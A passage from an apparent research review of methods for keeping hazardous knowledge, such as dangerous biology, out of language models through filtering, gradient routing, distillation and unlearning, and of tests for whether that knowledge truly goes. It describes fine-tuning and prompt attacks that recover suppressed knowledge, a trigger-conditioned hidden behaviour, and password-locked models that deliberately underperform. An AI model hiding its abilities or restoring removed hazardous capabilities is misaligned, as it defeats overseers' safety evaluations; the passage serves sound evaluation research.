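When α is small, the early steps of distillation therefore tend to pull the student back toward the teacher. The student also starts with much of the teacher's structure. If the noise values are about as large as the weights, the student's starting weights at α = 0.6 and β = 0.1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the teacher's. In the Gemma experiment, which added no noise, the student's starting weights were exactly three-quarters of the teacher's.

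However, training on outputs can restore only what affects those outputs. The preference showed freely in the cat-loving teacher's behavior, and the letter-counting teacher could still count. An unlearned teacher's hidden ability may have almost no influence on its answers and so contribute almost nothing to J(θ_T − θ_S). But the hidden ability may share weights with wanted abilities, in which case repairing those could also restore it.

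A student can pick up a trait that isn't visible in its training data. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French only when a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on number sequences from that teacher. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. The teacher's French is closer to a hidden ability, but the teacher still used it whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. No one seems to have published an experiment that tests for subliminal learning in a damaged copy of an unlearned model.

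Researchers also disagree about whether the effect occurs when every weight is trained, as in UNDO. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared under full fine-tuning and attributed it to LoRA, which most of these experiments used. Tang and colleagues found it under full fine-tuning in a model with 160 million weights, so we can't assume that full training prevents it.

Lee and colleagues' own relearning tests are the best evidence available on whether a hidden ability leaks back during distillation. Leakage would have made the student relearn the ability faster, so their robustness figures already include it. With heavy damage, the small models came close to the oracle, so any leakage was probably small. The Gemma result is less reassuring, because the damage was light and the distillation short. Distilling for a thousand times longer would repair the model's general knowledge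 but also give a hidden ability more time to return. Starting the student from random weights avoids most of this risk but takes more compute.

### Distilling only to make a model smaller

Most developers distil to get a cheaper model with the same abilities. According to *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova et al., 2026), DeepSeek used distillation to pass the reasoning ability of its R1 model to smaller Qwen and Llama models. If the teacher can still help with a dangerous task, its outputs can teach the student to do so too. A small student may be worse at the task because it has less capacity, but the procedure does not specifically remove dangerous abilities.

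Leaving dangerous examples out of the distillation data may not be enough, because the student learns from all the probabilities the teacher assigns. Lee and colleagues imagine a teacher that knows a company has data centres in two cities, one of them secret. Even if the developer removes every sentence about the secret one, a harmless sentence about the other will lead the teacher to give both cities a high probability. In their preliminary experiment with children's stories, the student acquired the unwanted skill without seeing any examples of it. The same filtering did keep a student from learning Korean, which seldom appears in the same contexts as English. Hazardous biology overlaps with ordinary biology far more than Korean does with English, so the result from the children's stories is probably the better guide.

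Mansurov and colleagues found that a smaller student model can acquire a teacher's knowledge through unrelated material. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights on the training questions of ARC-Challenge, a science exam, then distilled it into a model with 0.6 billion weights using general questions and answers. The student's accuracy on the exam's test questions rose from 50.0% to 57.3%. A student distilled from a teacher that had not trained on the exam scored 49.2%. Distillation using number sequences from the exam-trained teacher raised the student's accuracy from 50.0% to 56.3%.

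Most of these results come from only a single training run, and the students were already pretrained, so some of the gain may come from making better use of knowledge they already had. But a company that distils a large model into a small one often starts from a pretrained student too, and that student may have learned hazardous material before distillation began.

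## Keeping hazardous knowledge out, or in a removable part, during training

All the methods so far start with a network that has already learned the unwanted material. A developer who trains a model from scratch can instead remove hazardous text from the training data, or confine what the model learns from that text to a few chosen weights and then delete those weights.

### Filtering the training text

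In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models that differed only in how much text on hazardous biology their training data contained. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens came from a mixture with a higher share of science and instruction text.

Both filters used a list of 6,178 technical terms from the papers that accompany WMDP's biology questions, and flagged any document that contained at least two of them. On a labelled test set, the list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The strong filter deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training run and 9.36% of those in the final mixture. On the final mixture, the weak filter deleted only the flagged documents that a small classifier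 also judged hazardous, which removed 4.96%. Every version of the filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The table shows accuracy after training. Both sets of WMDP questions leave out items that models can answer by shortcuts. In the "separate answers" set, the model never sees the four options together, and its choice is the answer it gives the highest probability. Guessing would score about 25% in every column.

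| Model | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, separate answers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

The filtered models are close to chance on the separate answers but keep half or more of the unfiltered model's lead over chance on multiple choice. Some relevant knowledge may have passed the filter or followed from ordinary biology, or the models may still have had ways to guess. Extra practice on multiple-choice questions raised the scores of the filtered and unfiltered models equally, by about two points, so the filtered models' lower scores weren't simply due to unfamiliarity with the format. O'Brien and colleagues had trained the unfiltered model only until it reached 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, so it had fairly little knowledge for filtering to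 prevent.

### Relearning after filtering

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains small add-on weights at several layers. Harmless text should produce the same hidden states as before, but hazardous text should produce hidden states at right angles to the original ones, so that later layers cannot use them. The method resembles RMU, which pushes the hidden states for hazardous text toward a random direction. A second version added latent adversarial training, which disturbs the hidden states during training to bring back the unwanted answers and teaches the model to withhold them anyway.

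Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking looked about as good as filtering, slightly better on multiple choice and slightly worse on the separate answers. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on papers about the hazardous topics, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. EleutherAI, which led the work, reports in a shorter account, *Deep Ignorance*, that the circuit-breaking models returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little of this training. The filtered models also improved but were still noticeably below that level at the end.

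Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles distinguishes hidden knowledge from absent knowledge more clearly. It quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't raise the filtered models' WMDP scores at all. If the articles had supplied the answers, the filtered models would have improved too, so the circuit-breaking model must already have contained them.

WMDP has no standard comparison model that was never trained on the hazardous material. These filtered models are close to that, apart from whatever the filter missed. Their slow relearning therefore gives an estimate of how much training a model needs to learn the material when it really lacks it, and doesn't show that filtering outperforms removal. Models treated with circuit breaking need far less training to relearn the material.

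The cost is still low in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one of these fine-tuning runs takes about $50 of computing time, and that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. They treat 305 million tokens as enough for full recovery, whereas EleutherAI reports a remaining gap. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to fine-tune for a hundred steps could easily continue for thousands. They think good data may be the real obstacle, because WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, but they don't know how well an attack would work with a cheaper dataset.

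### Where filtering doesn't help

A model can use information it never learned if somebody puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but when given them, scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model. That counts as a capability under the definition used here, since pasting in a paper or connecting a search tool is a realistic way to use a model. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can already find the right paper gains less from the model.

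Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstracts. However, none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstracts supplied. Fine-tuning removes circuit breaking, which was the only part of the combination that stopped the model from using the abstracts.

Filtering may also work less well on tendencies than on facts. Earlier studies found that models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works when the knowledge is precise and appears in few documents. A model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. Similarly, Sondej and colleagues' unlearning method worked much better on hazardous biology than on text about animal abuse.

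Deleting a subject from the training data also doesn't guarantee that a model learns nothing relevant to it. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) nevertheless reports that a linear readout of Evo 2's hidden states predicted the virulence of influenza strains 77% better than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The paper concludes that Evo 2 probably held this knowledge despite the filtering. That may be too strong, because the readout itself was trained on labelled examples of virulence, and a chatbot is a weak baseline for genetic data. A version of Evo 2 trained on the viral genomes would be a better comparison.

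### Filtering words instead of documents

A document about farming may contain one paragraph on a dangerous pathogen. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep that paragraph or discard the text about farming too. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

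Rathi and Radford used a classifier to label each token as medical or not. The classifier used the words on both sides of the token, since "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. They then tried two ways of filtering the medical tokens. With loss masking, the model still reads these tokens but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each one with a placeholder, so the model never reads it. In models with 521 million weights, token filtering made medical text as hard to predict as document filtering did, with less damage to performance on biology.

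The largest model trained with removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and one, when asked about bone cysts, said that they "are a type of bacteria". Their results in other subjects hardly changed.

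Restoring the missing knowledge would take far less than 7,000 times as much training. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion weights, the token-removal model needed 13 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU, the loss-masking model 3 times as many, and the document-filtering model 1.5 times as many. The filtered models had already learned English and a good deal of biology, so they could learn medicine from far less text than a new network would need.

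Rathi and Radford also trained the models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The token-removal model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but didn't refuse noticeably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A model that knows less about a subject therefore isn't necessarily harder to control on that subject, though the filtering method seems to matter.

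### Larger models and the cost of relearning

Filtering has more effect on larger models because they would otherwise learn more from the data it removes. Maiwald and colleagues trained models to predict missing parts of proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. In one test, they compared the models' predictions with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect a protein. Over this range of sizes, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models but by only 0.071 in the filtered ones. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both.

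The effect of filtering varied widely between viruses. In the largest model, filtering reduced the correlation by 0.342 for retroviruses but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. Filtering tended to reduce performance most where the unfiltered model predicted proteins best, so a good average result may be a poor guide to how well filtering works for a particular pathogen.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost performance. The cost rose with model size but was no more than about $80 even for the largest model.

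Results from language models are less encouraging about how relearning changes with size. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much medical text a filtered model needed before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives these amounts in thousands of tokens. The last two columns show results for document filtering combined with either RMU after training or a form of suppression during training.

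| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130 | 160 | 170 | 390 |
| 224 million | 120 | 180 | 170 | 470 |
| 521 million | 120 | 180 | 160 | 1,580 |
| 1,030 million | 100 | 230 | 150 | 2,090 |

With document filtering alone, the largest model needed slightly less text to relearn than the smallest. It had also read about nine times as much text in pretraining, so the text it needed was less than a tenth as large a share of its pretraining text. Rathi and Radford also found that this share fell as models grew, but Maiwald and colleagues found that it rose in their protein models. One possible reason is that Maiwald and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount of data, while in the language-model studies larger models were trained on more.

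The 100,000 tokens in this table are also far fewer than the 305 million in O'Brien and colleagues' test, probably in large part because the two groups measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, well before it can answer difficult questions about their contents. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the training settings that restored each model fastest. Comparing methods within a study is therefore much more reliable than comparing token counts across studies.

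### Suppression during pretraining

In their own method, DETER, Glarou and Jaggi first removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training tokens. Then, throughout pretraining, they followed every 50 ordinary training steps with one step of gradient ascent on the most strongly medical of the removed documents, to make the model worse at predicting them.

The largest model treated this way needed 20 times as much medical text as a model that only had its data filtered. It predicted general text almost as well as the unfiltered model and did modestly worse on biology.

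A result this strong is a little suspicious by the standard used here. The filtered model never trained on those documents, so the amount of training it needs to learn medicine already reflects their absence. Something other than missing knowledge must explain why the suppressed model needs 20 times as much. Suppression has probably left the network in a state from which medicine is harder to learn, much as BECON makes training on hazardous data inefficient. The advantage also shrank with longer training. When Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning to 0.08% of the pretraining length, or about 16 million tokens, the suppressed models resisted medical questions no better than the token-filtered ones, though still better than those with document filtering alone.

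O'Brien and colleagues also tried to go beyond filtering by adding invented documents full of false hazardous biology to the final training mixture. They hoped that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. The false documents slowed relearning slightly on multiple-choice questions, but on the other tests they made the models no more resistant to relearning, and sometimes less. The false documents may have familiarised the models with the subject's vocabulary, which helps in guessing.

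*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a more general reason to distinguish what a model knows from how fast it can relearn. If a developer filters out every hazardous example, the finished weights are statistically independent of those examples, but this does not limit how fast fine-tuning can teach the material. In one experiment, rescaling two sets of attention weights left a model's outputs and the information it held unchanged. Yet after 293 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the rescaled version reached 69.3% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for the original. This result comes from particular runs and a short attack, but it shows that a difference in relearning speed can come from how the weights are arranged.

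### Steering knowledge into chosen neurons

Filtering depends on finding the hazardous text. In *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), the developer trains the model on this text but controls which weights it changes. In ordinary training, each example produces a correction for every weight. Gradient routing multiplies some of these corrections by zero or by a small number, depending on the example. The developer can therefore direct what the model learns from virology text, for example, into a small group of neurons and later delete those neurons.

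Cloud and colleagues tested this on a model with 28 million weights that wrote children's stories, aiming to remove its ability to write about trees and forests. They added extra neurons to some layers, then trained the model from scratch. They greatly reduced how much the original neurons in those layers learned from selected words in the tree stories, so that most of this learning happened in the extra neurons. After training, they deleted the extra neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage.

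Gradient routing worked best when some of the tree stories had no label. A filter lets unlabelled stories through, and the model learns from them. Given the same incomplete labels, a model trained with gradient routing was worse at tree stories than one trained on filtered data, and it remained worse after retraining on 64 such stories. When every story had the right label, filtering was the most robust method. Gradient routing then resisted retraining only about as well as RMU, once Cloud and colleagues had allowed for the general damage it did.

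The method tolerates missing labels because of what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on the labelled stories creates features for trees in the extra neurons. When the model then trains on an unlabelled story about trees, those neurons are already active and help to predict it. This leaves less error to correct, so there is less pressure on the other neurons to learn about trees.

In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single entry of the hidden state, but that entry also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. Absorption did not occur in an alternative design where each story passed through only one of two separate modules. The removable module took no part in predicting unlabelled tree stories, so the other module learned them.

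Cloud and colleagues also trained a model with 0.7 billion weights, routing 20 words common in virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting the neurons initially hurt the model's performance more on general text than on hazardous biology. The researchers then fine-tuned the model briefly on general text and retrained it on two hazardous-biology documents. Compared with before the deletion, its average loss was 0.182 higher on other hazardous-biology documents and 0.032 higher on general text. This means the model gave the correct next word about 17% less probability in hazardous biology and 3% less in general text. The deletion was selective, but a 17% reduction after so little retraining is far from a complete loss of hazardous knowledge.

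### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made the separation stricter in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They set aside a few neurons and one attention head in every block of the network as the removable part, then sorted the training text into three groups and treated each differently.

| Text | While the model reads it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | The whole network is active | Only the removable part |
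| Labelled as wanted | The removable part is switched off | Only the rest of the network |
| No label | The whole network is active | Everything |

The earlier method blocked corrections as they passed back through the neurons. This distorted the corrections for other weights and still let some unwanted text change the network outside the removable part. Selective gradient masking calculates all the corrections normally, then discards those for the protected weights. The rest of the network is also trained with the removable part switched off, so it can work without that part.

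Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the Spanish. They deliberately left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the removable part, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so in effect less than 1% of the unlabelled text had reached the rest of the network. This share was smaller in larger models, though the largest they tested was tiny by current standards.

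They then trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using Wikipedia's imperfect topic labels. A weak filter deleted the biology articles, and a strict one also deleted those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much biology text each model needed during fine-tuning to predict biology as well as an unfiltered model. The last column compares this with the roughly 137 million tokens of biology in the full training set.

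| Method | Biology tokens to recover | Share of the original biology text |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | 9% |
| Weak filter | 85 million | 62% |
| Strict filter | 92 million | 67% |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | 67% |

This is some of the best evidence that deleting weights can remove a capability. The model was trained on every biology article, but after the deletion it relearned the subject as slowly as models trained without those articles. Relearning took about two-thirds as much biology text as the original training had contained.

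Selective gradient masking left the model slightly worse at general text than the filtered models, which may explain some of its slowness in relearning, since a weaker model may learn anything more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general performance as the masked model. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the masked model's relearning curve met that of the weakly filtered model. The method therefore appears to match a weak filter, and its apparent tie with the strict filter may be partly due to its weaker general performance.

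Reaching the same general performance with masking took 5 to 6% more computation than ordinary training. But one run gives the developer two models, a complete one for trusted users and one without the removable part for everybody else. Shilov and colleagues expect the second model, like a model trained on filtered data, to use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt. Their models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP, so the results are based on how well the models predict text.

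### Why this differs from pruning a finished model

Pruning a finished model requires finding where a capability is stored, and that capability may share weights with abilities worth keeping. Pochinkov and Schoots made a model worse at general text when they deleted neurons for programming, and Orgad and colleagues could not isolate factual recall without harming other behaviour. With gradient routing, the developer chooses where the capability will be stored before training starts. The original method still let some of the text labelled as hazardous change the rest of the network. Selective gradient masking prevents this, so any hazardous knowledge in the rest of the network has to come from unlabelled text or from related subjects.

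In an ordinary model, later layers learn to depend on the output of earlier neurons, so removing some neurons can disconnect abilities that are still present. A network trained with selective gradient masking is trained from the beginning to work without its removable part. If it fails at biology after that part is deleted, a broken connection is a less likely explanation.

Jin and colleagues' experiment falls between the two cases. They used the same kind of masking to move hazardous knowledge into removable experts, but in models that had already learned it. They froze the attention blocks and the shared experts during this stage, so any hazardous knowledge stored there remained. The original experts also kept theirs, except for what they lost while training on general text. This probably explains much of why the models still scored far above chance on WMDP's biology questions after the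 removable experts were deleted.

To control hazardous knowledge during training, the developer must decide what counts as hazardous before seeing what the model can do. If the developer discovers a danger only after training, they have to retrain the model or use methods that work on finished networks.

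## How to test whether a capability is gone

After pruning, unlearning or distilling a model, a developer still has to test whether the unwanted capability remains. The tests range from asking the model questions to retraining it for thousands of steps. If a test recovers knowledge that the test itself couldn't have supplied, the knowledge was hidden, but a failed test doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because another method or more effort might recover it.

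| Test | If the knowledge appears | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | The treatment failed | It may be absent, blocked or disconnected |
| Varied prompts | The model kept it, unless the prompt supplied it | Another prompt may work |
| Reading the hidden states | The model kept it, unless the decoder learned it in training | It may be in weights that the test doesn't reach |
| Changing the hidden states | The weights kept it, unless the change taught the model to pass the test | Another change may work |
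| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | It was hidden | The text may have been too unrelated to revive it |
| Fine-tuning on related text | It was hidden, or the training taught it | Recovery needs more training, or different training |
| Same fine-tuning on a never-trained model | If the treated model learns faster, it probably kept something | If both learn equally fast, removal is likely |

Direct questions are the weakest test, because small changes in wording can alter the result. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that unlearned models made many errors on the questions used for unlearning but far fewer on differently phrased ones. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), questions that required several steps of reasoning often recovered more of the unlearned information than direct questions did. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal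 in Unlearning Methods* (2025) tested a model treated with ELM, a method that trains a model to write as someone unfamiliar with the subject would. Rewording the prompts raised the model's WMDP biology score to 57.3%, not far below the untreated model's 66.5%.

One answer per question is also too few. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a fact may appear in only some of a model's answers. If it appears in 2% of them, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 answers is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. *Leak@k* (2025) samples many answers for this reason, and reports that models trained to forget information still leak it on the TOFU, MUSE and WMDP benchmarks.

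What researchers find in a model's hidden states depends on how they decode them. Simple linear readouts had found almost nothing in models treated with the unlearning method RMU. Reisizadeh and colleagues used a decoder that writes out whole answers, and it recovered more of the targeted knowledge from RMU models than from models treated with NPO or its variant SimNPO. Yet RMU had appeared to remove the most knowledge when models were tested on multiple-choice questions, scoring 31.2% compared with 42.5% for NPO and 41.6% for SimNPO.

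Changing a model's hidden states can make it seem to have a capability it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues used 32 practice questions to find a change that led to correct answers in their filtered models, which had seen very little hazardous biology. The change worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, but not when the model had to judge each answer separately. They suspect the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests. In an unlearned model, the same rise in multiple-choice scores would have looked like recovered knowledge.

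### When the test supplies the answer

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that fine-tuning can produce the same kind of false alarm. They trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy then rose on questions about other invented authors it had never encountered. The biographies evidently have enough in common for a model to guess better after seeing a few. An unlearned model would probably improve in the same way. To tell recovered knowledge from better guessing, a researcher therefore needs to run the same fine-tuning on a model that never learned the material.

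They also suspect prompts optimised by a computer search, because the prompt itself may supply the answers. A 100-token prefix can carry about 1,500 bits of information, and the answers to 55% of WMDP's biology questions take only about 1,430 bits. The prefix therefore has room for those answers, but this doesn't show that it contains them. A search that uses fewer than ten questions could get the answers to the others only from the models it runs. However, this attack compares the unlearned model with the original, which does contain the answers, so they could have come from there.

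Feng and colleagues then trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it overfitted, and optimised a prefix on that model. The prefix raised the original Llama's score from 39.9% to 53.8%, although that model hadn't been trained on the questions. The prefix may have carried answers or just improved the model's test technique, but in either case the gain wasn't recovery from unlearning.

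### Deeb and Roger's held-out facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a fine-tuning test that avoids much of this problem. They define removal by asking what would have happened if a fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949, and the model had learned that instead, then complete unlearning should leave weights that give no clue which date was the true one. In symbols,

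I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can directly calculate how much information about a set of facts remains in a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by trying to recover the facts. They choose facts that give no clues about one another, such as the dates of unrelated events. They make the model unlearn all of these facts, retrain it on some, and test it on the rest. The retraining can undo a general suppression of such facts, but it can't supply the held-out answers.

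Suppose a model knows 100 such facts, and each test question has four options. A developer unlearns all 100, retrains the model on 80 and tests it on the other 20. If the facts are gone, the model should get about 5 right by guessing. If it gets 17, the facts were hidden, since guessing would score that high only about three times in 100 million. A score of 8 would be inconclusive, because guessing gives 8 or more about one time in ten. Deeb and Roger divide the unlearned model's score by the original model's score after the same retraining. If the original model gets 19 and the unlearned model gets 17, the recovery rate is 17/19, or 89%.

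The researchers unlearned facts from Llama 3 8B using RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers. The facts came from dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU, and 785 WMDP questions, which they selected from 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity to reduce overlap. They used plain sentences for unlearning, then retrained the model on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on another 157.

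Recovery rates were at least 88% for every method on all three kinds of fact, when unlearning had reduced accuracy on the material to be kept by no more than 5%. The paper's summary describes this as 88% of the accuracy before unlearning, but it is 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. The rate also counts lucky guesses. If the original scored 70%, a rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, or 81% of the original's lead over guessing. A model that had lost everything would still have a rate of 36% from guessing. The result is still strong evidence that most of the knowledge was hidden.

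Facts learned in a final round of fine-tuning were harder to recover after two of the three unlearning methods. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birth years for invented people, then unlearned them. The recovery rate was below 35% for those two methods but still high for RMU. A model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model knew nearly all of them, a recovery rate below 35% is close to what the retraining alone would produce. TOFU and MUSE also use material that models learn through fine-tuning, so success on those benchmarks may not carry over to knowledge from pretraining.

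An early draft reported that the birth years did come back. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to discover that a few names appeared twice with different dates. After they removed the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for those two methods. Small flaws in a dataset can evidently reverse a test's result.

The test could miss facts hidden one at a time, in separate places in a model. Deeb and Roger tried to create a difficult case by storing birth years in the first half of the network and allowing unlearning to change only the second half. They also hid some birth years while making the model keep others. Accuracy on the hidden birth years fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. The test design doesn't suit skills, because practice on some programming problems helps with others, so programming can't be divided into independent facts.

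### How well one attack predicts another

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared 11 attacks on the same 65 models. They made 64 of the models by applying eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saving versions at different stages, then added one public version. Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. The other six changed the hidden states or the weights, including one that pruned 15% of the weights with Wanda.

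The table gives WMDP biology scores, as percentages, for the best version from five of the methods.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on hidden states or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

Testing with prompts alone would suggest that circuit breaking had removed the knowledge almost completely. TAR held up best against attacks on the hidden states or weights, but it badly damaged the model, whose conversation score fell from 0.78 to 0.12.

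On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. Che and colleagues then used a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The researchers who had built the defences didn't have access to it. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning is therefore a useful warning of what an unknown prompt might do, even for a model whose weights stay secret. Feng and colleagues call fine-tuning an upper limit on the success of other attacks, but it isn't a strict limit, because the private attack did better on five models.

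Attacks on the hidden states or weights also helped predict how well the strongest prompt attack would do. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks, and 0.83 when the four could include other kinds. The gain is modest, perhaps because the attacks' success rates are so closely related. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in those rates, so passing all 11 attacks is much weaker evidence that a capability is gone than passing 11 unrelated tests.

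Che and colleagues say that fine-tuning undid the unlearning within 16 steps, although their list of runs includes some of 25 and 50 steps. The exact limit doesn't affect their most striking result, which is that one step of training on general biology text raised the WMDP score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. A single step can hardly have taught a model that much hazardous biology.

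### What a failed recovery attempt proves

A failed attempt to recover a capability shows that recovery takes more effort than the tester spent, or a different approach. O'Brien and colleagues' comparison of published attacks that try to recover hazardous biology knowledge shows how much that effort varies. The longest run was 8 steps in Hu et al., 3,000 in Łucki et al. and 10,000 in O'Brien et al. Steps differ in size and content, but a model that withstood the 8-step attack might easily have failed against the longer ones.

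The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also matters. If it is too low, fine-tuning may leave the capability hidden, and if it is too high, it can ruin the model. Deeb and Roger therefore tried several rates and reported the best result. For RepNoise, which is meant to resist fine-tuning, they searched more widely and raised accuracy to the level the original model reached after fine-tuning. Averaging over the rates would have made the defence look better than it was, since an attacker needs only one rate that works.

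Taking the best of many runs inflates the score a little because some runs are lucky. Deeb and Roger, using two test sets of 157 questions, estimate a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points. Running the same search on a never-trained model and reporting its best result too would correct for most of this inflation.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran such searches on 21 open-weight models, including some with added defences. They used nine attacks and tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. They measured harmful answers with StrongREJECT, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74.

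The limit on lost ability excludes attacks that only appear to succeed, since a badly damaged model may agree to every harmful request and still give little help with any of them. When the researchers maximised harmfulness without the limit, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

*TamperBench* also shows how much a test's result can depend on the strength of the attack. After Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster, a deliberately weakened attack left Qwen3-8B with a harmfulness score of only 0.07, while the full-strength version gave a score of at least 0.82. These experiments tested refusal, which hides abilities by design, so they don't show whether any method removes knowledge. But unlearning should be tested just as thoroughly. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which developers often reported that their defences withstood thousands of steps of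 fine-tuning, while other researchers' attacks showed that the best defences withstood only several hundred.

### Checking the tests on a known hidden ability

When a test finds no sign of a capability in a treated model, usually nobody knows whether the capability is gone or the test missed it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training capable models to do their best when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the models' full ability without using the password. They knew the ability was still there, so any method that failed to restore it had missed it.

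Fine-tuning on good answers worked well. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and maths, a single example was often enough to restore most of the hidden ability. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on one area of maths also restored ability in the others, even when each area had its own password.

Other approaches recovered only part of the ability or almost none of it. When the training examples came from a weaker model and were often wrong, performance stayed well below its true level, however many examples the researchers used. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so the model has to get some right on its own. The locked maths model imitated a model that was very bad at maths, so it rarely produced a correct answer to reward. Training on subjects outside the locked ones didn't help much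 either, which is another reason not to conclude that a capability is gone when training on unrelated text fails to restore it.

Greenblatt and colleagues also used a small artificial task to compare models locked by fine-tuning with models locked from the start of training. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. A test that reveals a capability hidden by late fine-tuning may therefore need more data if the capability was hidden earlier in training.

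Good examples may be hardest to get when they matter most, because testers can't write demonstrations at the level of a model whose hidden ability exceeds their own. Weaker demonstrations may bring out only part of that ability. Password-locked models are also an easy case, for one reason. The password restores their blocked abilities immediately, which shows that those abilities are still connected to the output. A test that unlocks them might still miss knowledge that unlearning or pruning has disconnected.

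### Shortcuts in the questions

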